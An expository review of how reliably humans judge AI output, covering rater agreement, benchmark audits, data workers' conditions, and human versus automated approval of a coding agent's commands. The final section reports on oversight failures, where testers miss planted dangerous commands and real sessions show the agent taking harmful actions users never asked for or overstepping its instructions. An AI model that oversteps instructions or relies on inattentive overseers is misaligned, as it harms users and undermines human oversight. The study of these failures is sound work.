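In HealthBench, a test of medical AI, physicians judge whether an AI's answer meets a stated criterion, such as seeking missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 35% of cases.

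Several other studies from 2026 allow a comparison:

- Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms.
- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people whether an AI's reply broke one specific rule.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care.
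- *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas.

| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | which piece of professional work was better | 71% | not reported |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | whether a medical answer met a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 (calculated from the figures above) |
| Kim and colleagues | whether a criticism was correct | 85.8% | 0.28 |
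| Kim and colleagues | how significant it was, on three levels | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | whether a reply broke a specific rule | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | which reply was better | not reported | 0.52 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | which research idea was better | 44% | not reported |

The scientists' agreement rate of 85.8% is close to *EUDAIMONIA*'s 88.9%, but their kappa is much lower. They considered most criticisms correct, and their figures imply that when one of them called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. They were experts in the paper's subfield, so the low kappa may reflect the difficulty of the question more than the scientists' ability. The *EUDAIMONIA* figure is based on only 90 comparisons.

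In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, far more often than the people did. Two similar models may have the same biases, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they were more accurate.

### Why people prefer different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of human ratings that developers use to train language models. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers for helpfulness. People preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

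The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each collection and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each collection, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
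| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the AI's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. That's plausible for a choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, which can't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. Almost any two answers differ somewhat in length or format, so a disagreement can usually be attributed to style even if a mistake caused it.

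Errors in the answers also played a part in up to a quarter of the disagreements. One rater may have noticed an error that another missed, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered. Developers often settle such cases by majority vote, so three raters who didn't check the facts would outvote one who did and was right.

### Two committees for the same papers

Scientific conferences provide a larger test of expert agreement, in which reviewers judge human work without seeing an AI's suggestion. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

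Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who organised the 2014 experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. They report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. The kappas work out at about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. In both experiments, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

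The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement. It counts 118 papers as agreements, although their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews and no committee decided on them. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 27%.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. In HealthBench, by contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about both clearly good and clearly bad answers, and split over those in between. This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' verdicts.

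Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of their responses, these reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee missed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had found. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers and don't show how common such misses were.

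Cortes and Lawrence also divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed leniency, quality and the remainder each accounted for about half of the variation. They call the remainder subjective opinion, but their model can't distinguish opinion from carelessness or a gap in knowledge, because all three would make one reviewer's score differ from the others'.

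### Asking the same person twice

Reviewers may disagree because the question is unclear, their values differ, they are careless or the item is hard to judge. Asking each reviewer to judge the same item again a few days later helps to separate these causes, because a person's values and expertise rarely change in that time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

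Suppose, ignoring ties, that each person has a fixed preference and that each judgment reflects it with probability *q*. Two judgments by the same person, or by two people with identical preferences, then match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 68% when *q* is 80%. Agreement rates like those for InstructGPT or GDPval could therefore occur without differences in taste, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate and the tasks were different.

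Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis. In another study, pathologists who saw the same atypia cases twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, most of the disagreement between pathologists would have occurred even if they had all applied the same standard.

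Reviewers seem to answer narrower questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24. No rating changed by more than one point.

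Reviewers who answer inconsistently may still be able to judge correctly. On a question with two possible answers, a person who answers differently the second time was right once. They may have looked more carefully that time or just guessed. Either way, more reviewers can help. If three people each judge correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Adding people does not help if they all make the same mistake.

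### Context, instructions and discussion

If reviewers disagree because they lack information, supplying it should reduce their disagreement. HealthBench offers indirect evidence. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations had missing context or ambiguous wording, and which involved questions that medicine has not settled. The raters disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

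This suggests that missing information causes more disagreement than medical difficulty does. But nobody added the missing context and had physicians judge the same cases again, and the physicians may have been applying different criteria to different kinds of conversation. The categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in how strict the physicians were explained only about 2% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't say how much of that variation came from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments.

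Clear instructions probably explain part of *EUDAIMONIA*'s high kappa, since its raters checked for one named fault instead of judging overall quality. Only an experiment that gave raters different instructions for the same items could confirm this. A precise rule, such as requiring fewer than 200 words, can also produce agreement by leaving out what matters.

Discussion can also raise agreement. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two medical experts agreed 64% of the time when judging the factual precision of AI-written conclusions. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed 72% of the time in a second round. Their agreement on whether the AI had left out important facts rose from 78% to 86%. No other pair did both rounds without discussion, so the increases may instead reflect easier items in the second round.

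Even a real improvement in agreement may mean only that two people have adopted the same view. NeurIPS provides a stricter test because its two committees discussed the same papers separately. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and author responses, and 0.586 afterwards. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so someone who saw only one committee would have found perfect agreement.

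### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement can also come from a shared source, such as an AI's suggestion. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), people checked AI replies for social bias, and their majority verdict matched an AI judge's label 79% of the time. Where they had disagreed with the AI, the researchers showed them its label and reasoning and asked whether the label was acceptable. Counting the accepted labels as matches raised the figure to 97%. The AI's reasoning may have persuaded people because it was sound, but the researchers rightly warn against treating the 97% as independent agreement.

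People can share a bias even when no AI has suggested an answer. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five AI models label teachers' messages to an AI tool, using 72 possible labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between two people's labels averaged 0.52, and the overlap between a person's and a model's averaged 0.30, so the models did worse by the usual standard. Yet an education expert who didn't know who had chosen the labels preferred the people's in 51.5% of cases and the models' in 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For some labels, the expert rejected an interpretation that the people shared. Because only one expert judged the labels, the study shows that agreement and perceived quality can differ, but not whose labels were right.

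Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They instructed AI models to answer in an assertive or a cautious style, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked about 60 of the answers in each style themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

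| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Largest share of errors the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they are based on so few answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels may be biased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

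Two reviewers who each flagged 2.2% of the assertive answers would agree on at least 95.6% of them, while missing most of the errors. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the crowdworkers' AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers considered good agreement.

In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. But checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject, because it requires a search. The instructions told people to use Wikipedia or Google, but at the study's rates of pay, a typical pair of answers took less than three minutes, and people had to check both for seven kinds of error. With more time or better pay, they might have found many of the errors they missed.

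## Audits of labelled data and of the conditions of labelling

Reviewers who agree with one another may all have missed the same error. An audit can reveal this because someone rechecks the finished work with more time, better sources or more expertise than the first reviewers had. Audits of well-known datasets have found many wrong labels and unfair questions. Explaining those errors also requires knowing how the first reviewers worked, and much of the evidence on that comes from journalists, unions and the workers themselves.

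### How an audit works

An auditor rechecks a sample of labelled items and compares the results with the labels on file. If the sample is random, the auditor can use its error rate to estimate the whole dataset's. For example, 20 wrong labels in a random sample of 200 suggest an error rate of 10%, give or take about four percentage points.

Random checking is slow when errors are rare, so auditors often start with items that look suspicious. They find more errors that way, but the error rate among those items is higher than in the whole dataset, so they can safely report only a minimum rate for the dataset. For example, if they confirm 30 errors in a dataset of 1,000 items, at least 3% of its labels are wrong.

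Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and an auditor recognises 90% of those but also objects to 5% of the correct ones. The auditor will report an error rate of about 9%, and about half of the labels reported as wrong will be correct. A second opinion on each reported error removes much of this problem.

Finally, the auditor tries to work out why the first reviewers made mistakes by sorting the errors into types and finding out what the reviewers saw, what their instructions required and how long they had. Sometimes the cause is clear, for example when the reviewers never received the document that settled the question. More often several explanations fit, because an expert auditor with an hour per item has both more skill and more time than a crowdworker with three minutes. An audit could separate the effects of skill and time by giving the original reviewers an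 hour per item and other experts three minutes, but the audits of well-known datasets described here did neither.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Developers score AI models on test sets, which are collections of images, texts or recordings with labels that are supposed to be correct. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) audited ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning, in which an algorithm flags items whose label on file differs from the one a model confidently predicts. People then checked the flagged items.

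On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the count excludes any errors the algorithm did not flag. Correcting the known errors left the ranking of AI models unchanged, though Northcutt and colleagues warn that label errors could lead developers to choose the wrong model.

A label error rate of 3.3% matters little when models score 60%. But if a model scores 95%, wrong labels could account for up to two thirds of its apparent mistakes. The audit measured how common the errors were but did not set out to explain them. The same wrong label can result from a careless click or from an inability to tell two species of bird apart.

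### Humanity's Last Exam

As AI models improved, researchers wrote harder tests, whose answers are also harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, written by experts around the world. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed official answers that seemed wrong.

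In 2025, FutureHouse used AI searches and human review to estimate that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

Scale AI, a data-labelling firm that helped create the test, then ran its own check and by September 2025 had put the figure at 18%. The figure rose to 25% when an answer counted as disputed if even one expert dissented, a rule Scale AI considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap may therefore come from how many experts had to object. The two checks also measured slightly different things. FutureHouse looked for published evidence against an answer, while Scale AI measured expert disagreement on a health-focused set of questions.

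The fact that settles a disputed question can be obscure. Critics of one question, about what insects called snakeflies eat, objected that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there could be no record of snakeflies feeding on the New Zealand species at issue. But according to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies there more than a century ago, and the insects failed to become established. A biologist could easily understand both points and still need an hour in a library to find them.

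The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The errors they missed are therefore poor evidence of a limit on cognitive capacity. The short time and the instructions both discouraged thorough checking, and the audit can't show which mattered more.

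FutureHouse partly blamed the incentives used to build the test. A question qualified only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a model that gives the right answer appears to fail when the official answer is wrong. This filter can raise the error rate even if the question writers were careful. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and AI models correctly answer 80% of the others, removing the questions that the models "pass" leaves reviewers with a set in which 21% of the official answers are wrong, about four times the original rate.

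### Coding tasks that reject correct solutions

Vague tasks and unfair tests are a different kind of fault, because they exist before any reviewer sees them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can fix real problems in Python programs. Each task comes from a fix that programmers had already made, and the model's solution has to pass tests connected with that fix, which the model cannot see. Some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct solutions.

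In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to each task, and selected 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

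| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for features the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task with a narrow test, the solution had to contain a function called get_annotation, a name the description did not mention. In another, with a wide test, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

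The 59.4% applies only to tasks that the model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. An audit that examines only failures can miss unfair tasks that a model solves. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a required detail recalled from the program's release notes.

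The reviewers in 2024 let 82 faulty tasks through, although three experts had looked at each. They had not written the vague descriptions or the unfair tests themselves. Some may have noticed a fault and judged it minor. Others may have missed it because a narrow test looks reasonable beside the solution it came with. To see the problem, a reviewer has to think of a different correct solution that the test would reject.

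By 2026, OpenAI could find such solutions among its models' failed attempts instead of having to imagine them. It also used more reviewers. If each engineer had an independent 30% chance of spotting a fault, at least one of three would spot it 66% of the time, and at least one of six 88% of the time. The additional evidence and reviewers could therefore explain much of the difference between the audits, even if the engineers in 2024 were just as able.

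### Time limits and pay

AI developers buy much of their labelling from outside firms. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, the client and the firm agree on an *average handling time* for each type of task, and this time determines deadlines.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median pay was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally.

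A rater at Telus, a firm that supplies workers to Google, said that raters had five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even when the video lasted three hours. Taking longer brought no extra pay. At $14 an hour, a typical wage at the firm, a rater who spends ten minutes on the video is paid for five and so earns $7 an hour. The limit both restricts the time for checking and financially penalises careful work, so an auditor who found errors in this rater's work could not easily tell whether lack of time or the pay had caused them.

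Workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described even harsher penalties. One former worker said that some projects allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On others, tasks expired after an hour, and the worker earned nothing for an expired task. Workers asked to provoke a fault in an AI model had two hours, and were not paid if they found none in that time. That rule gives someone with ten minutes left a strong reason to report a doubtful fault, so it could increase false alarms as well as misses.

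Pay varies widely. An Oxford study of 250 workers on platforms that AI companies use, reported by TIME, found that they spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks. Counting that time, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports from Kenya that low pay has persisted and that data labellers there have formed an association to fight for better conditions. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) also describes the work as largely precarious.

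Some newer jobs pay much better because they require expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that these workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who also have full-time jobs. The last group may be able to judge difficult answers but be tired when they do so. High pay doesn't guarantee good working conditions. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, June 2026) reports contractors' complaints about unpredictable work and unexplained dismissals.

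Monitoring adds to the pressure. A contractor on Google projects said she had five minutes for each fact-check and her employer watched the time closely. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* reported accusations that Scale AI had spied on the people who train AI for it.

### Rating answers outside one's expertise

In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which contract raters at Appen and Accenture said they reviewed answers from Google's chatbot very quickly for as little as $14 an hour.

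Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, based on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen, describes a rule change for raters at GlobalLogic in December 2024. Until then, they could skip questions that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" instead and note that they lacked the expertise. They could still skip a question if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required special consent.

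One contractor objected that skipping had let a better-qualified person rate the answer. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and that the combined ratings help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

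How much harm the rule does depends on how Google uses the notes. If Google ignores accuracy ratings from people who say they lack the expertise, those ratings can't mislead it, but some answers may get no competent check. If it combines all the ratings, a well-written wrong answer about medicine could score highly because a rater with no medical knowledge liked the style. A lawyer who rates medical answers has a capacity limit, but the limit comes from how the firm assigns the work, and sending the answers to a doctor would remove it.

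Lack of training has a similar effect. According to the union survey's summary, 87% of respondents regularly had to do tasks for which they lacked adequate training. But that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". Only 46% said this happened several times a week or more, while 37% said it happened at least once a month. Most respondents (86%) also said that the standards they had to meet were somewhat or very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy with written guidance that did not cover many of the AI answers they saw.

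Unclear standards make it harder to define an error. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. If an auditor later found that the worker's answer was right, the mistake would be the reviewer's, but a dataset that stores only the final label would not show who made it.

### Labels that come from another AI

Some labels that clients believe are human may come from an AI. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and software that detects AI-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate comes from a writing task, so it does not measure how often today's raters use one to judge answers.

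A rater who earns a fixed amount per task has an incentive to paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better, because this takes a fraction of the time. The resulting label may be more accurate, since Google DeepMind's fact-checker did better than unaided people on most sentences. But the client has paid for an independent human judgment and received an AI's, which may contain the same mistakes as the output under review.

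Undisclosed AI use by raters also makes an audit's results misleading. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will agree more often, and their shared errors will look like human errors. An auditor might conclude that the task is too hard for people, even though the raters never attempted it themselves.

### Why workers' accounts cannot count errors

The union survey reached people through worker networks and social media, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Its 160 respondents are also a small part of the workforce. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google alone may use as many as 12,000 AI contract workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article. Other workers may stay quiet because they fear losing work. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint alleging that Google's contract workers were illegally silenced over pay,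 after a team leader at GlobalLogic had circulated a union survey.

Even a representative survey could not measure how many errors time limits cause, because reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed. They can report that they had five minutes and felt rushed, but how rushed or confident they felt may not match how accurate they were. One fact-checker guessed from experience of the job that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, but this figure was not measured.

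The labelling firms have better data, because their software records how long each task takes and some firms test workers with items whose answers the firm already knows. A Telus worker said his employer runs such tests every week. But simply comparing fast and slow work would be misleading. Difficult items take longer and also produce more errors, so extra time could appear to make people less accurate.

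A firm could avoid this problem by varying time limits, training or pay at random and comparing miss rates on the known items. The audits show that datasets contain errors, and the workers' accounts show that many of them work under conditions that could cause errors. Until a firm publishes results from such a test, it will remain unclear how many of the errors those conditions caused.

### A project that trained its reviewers for months

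Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) organised the work differently in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. They wanted detailed descriptions of short videos, including how the camera moved and where each person stood. An AI wrote a first draft, a trained person explained what was wrong or missing, and the AI revised the draft. A second person then checked the result.

New workers typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training before they scored at least 90% on test videos. They learned distinctions that most viewers never learn, such as the difference between zooming in and moving the camera forward. Their success also reflects selection. Most were already video professionals, and anyone who could not reach 90% after three attempts at an exam had to leave. Of more than 600 applicants, about 20 went on to write corrections, and about eight of those became second reviewers.

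The project also tied pay to accuracy. A set of work consisted of ten videos with five captions each, and payment depended on how accurate the first worker had been:

| First worker's accuracy | First worker's pay per set | Second reviewer's pay per set |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% on every task | $35 | $15 |
| Below 90% but above 70% on some task | $30 | $20 |
| 70% or lower on some task | $25 | $25 |
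| 50% or lower on some task | $20 | $30 |
| 30% or lower on some task | $15 | $35 |

The total is always $50, so every dollar that a second reviewer gains for finding errors comes from the first worker. This gives the second reviewer a reason to look for errors, but also to invent them. The first worker can appeal an unfair correction, and managers check random batches. A reviewer whose work has serious problems must redo the batch, and three such incidents lead to suspension.

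Like other schemes that pay reviewers for finding real errors, this one stops giving them an incentive to look when errors become rare. If the first worker is at least 90% accurate on every task, the reviewer gets $15 whether or not they find the remaining errors, so only the random checks give them a reason to look.

The hourly pay was not unusually high. A video took 15 minutes on average, so a set took two and a half hours, and the first worker earned $12 to $14 an hour for good work. That is slightly less than the median in the US survey, although the two groups lived in different places and the project recruited in China as well as the United States. The project differed from ordinary labelling more in its training, its instructions and the link between pay and accuracy.

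Extra time cannot explain the better captions either. In a pilot study, untrained crowdworkers also took about 15 minutes per video, but they wrote everything themselves and had only a one-line instruction. Their captions averaged 110 words, compared with 405 in the final dataset, and contained more serious errors. Some workers clearly saw an effect but did not know what to call it. One described a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while zooming the opposite way, as a "weird warping effect".

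On a five-point scale, the crowdworkers' captions scored 3.2, the AI's drafts 3.9 and the final captions 5.0. The project's own best workers helped score them, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The workers, their instructions, the AI's role and the pay all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

In a separate test that isolates the second check more closely, Cen and colleagues trained one version of an AI model on the corrections as first written and another on the corrections after second reviewers had checked them. The first version picked the better of two captions 73.1% of the time and the second 89.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the second check removed errors that mattered, but how many can't be determined from these scores. The size of the gain is surprising because they report that 95% of captions were already accurate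 after one round of correction.

A few people with no background in video, including some of the paper's authors, also reached a professional standard after more than three months of training. Many motivated people may therefore be able to overcome the apparent lack of ability seen in the crowdworkers. But the training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason Cen and colleagues limited their first release to about 4,000 videos.

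## Logs and investigations of review in deployed systems

An audit of finished labels finds errors that reviewers missed, but it seldom shows how the reviewers worked. Software can log this by recording what people approve, how long they take and whether they open a file. These logs cover ordinary work with real consequences, and far more decisions than any experiment, but usually nobody knows which of the approved items were faulty. Accident investigators know that something went wrong and can often work out why a person missed it, but they study only failures that were discovered.

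### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for the work ahead.

An approval rate of 97% could result from careful review. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are harmful. A user who rejects all five, plus 25 harmless commands for other reasons, approves 97%, as does a user who rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all five harmful ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

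The rejected plans show that users are willing to object. They don't show that the same users could judge a command if they read it, because a plan describes the work in ordinary language and a user may reject it after changing their mind about what to build. Users may also check plans instead of commands. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Someone who has read the plan carefully may feel that they have already approved the commands that follow, which is reasonable as long as the agent keeps to the plan.

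The log also leaves out requests that users chose not to see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with no requests. If people silence routine requests first, the remaining ones are riskier than average, which makes the 97% more worrying. But if the least careful people silence everything, the remaining users are more careful than average.

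An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. The rise to 97% could mean that users had become less attentive or that the agent had improved.

### A trial with dangerous commands

To measure misses directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

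Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated checker, an AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Habit formed during the session may explain that decline, which resembles the loss of vigilance in experiments on long watches, but it can account for only a few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have blocked it 17% of the time instead of 13.6%. Most testers approved the command for some reason that was already present near the start, which may have been a habit they brought from other software or something else.

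The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect a change in which testers were still being counted, rather than individual testers getting worse. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the late figure comes only from people whose sessions ran past 50 requests. That group may include more people who approve without reading, because they get through requests quickly. Suppose half of the testers read the commands and block 34% of the dangerous ones, while the other half approve everything. Together they block 17%. If the readers make up only 15% of those who get past 50 requests, the late figure is about 5%, although nobody's attention has changed. Anthropic could test this by giving everyone sessions of the same length and placing the dangerous command at a random point.

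Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. Commands are terse, and a single word can determine whether one deletes something valuable. Anthropic considered these commands clearly dangerous, but does not say how much programming experience the testers had. If readers would recognise 90% of such commands, a detection rate of 13.6% means that about 15% of the testers read theirs. If instead every tester read the command, only 13.6% recognised the danger and acted on it. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by showing the testers the same commands afterwards, with no task to finish, and asking which were dangerous.

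Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to take the problem of unreadable commands seriously. To judge one step, a user may need to know the agent's goal, its earlier actions and the state of several programs, but this information is lengthy, scattered and quickly replaced. Without it, the user may be unable to judge a command that an experienced programmer would find alarming in context.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and a destructive command could damage only an artificial environment. Some may have recognised the danger and decided that it didn't matter there. Low stakes could explain much of the high miss rate at the start, but they can't by themselves explain why detection fell during the session, since the stakes stayed the same.

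Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't separate their ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones from their readiness to reject commands in general. In other tests, described in the earlier post, the automated checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

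### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic published the trial to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the automated checker as the default for most individual and team customers. The company benefits if its agents can work for hours without interruption, and it reports that business customers who adopted the checker complete about 25% more code changes. It also designed the trial and chose whom to compare with the checker.

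These points are a reason for outside researchers to repeat the trial with programmers working on their own code, though they don't show that the 13.6% is wrong. In the earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the automated checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

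The company also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with human approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. So harmful actions do get past human approval outside the laboratory. The gap is harder to interpret, because users chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how common such actions are in all sessions.

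### Who reviews AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which other people can discuss, correct or reject before someone merges it into the program. Public pull requests leave a record of who reviewed them, and several studies from 2026 use these records to compare AI-written code with human-written code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. Much of that figure is due to which projects use AI agents. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, also shows figures for projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests.

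| Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, all projects | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| AI-written, projects with both kinds | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Human-written, projects with both kinds | 35% | 35% | 31% |

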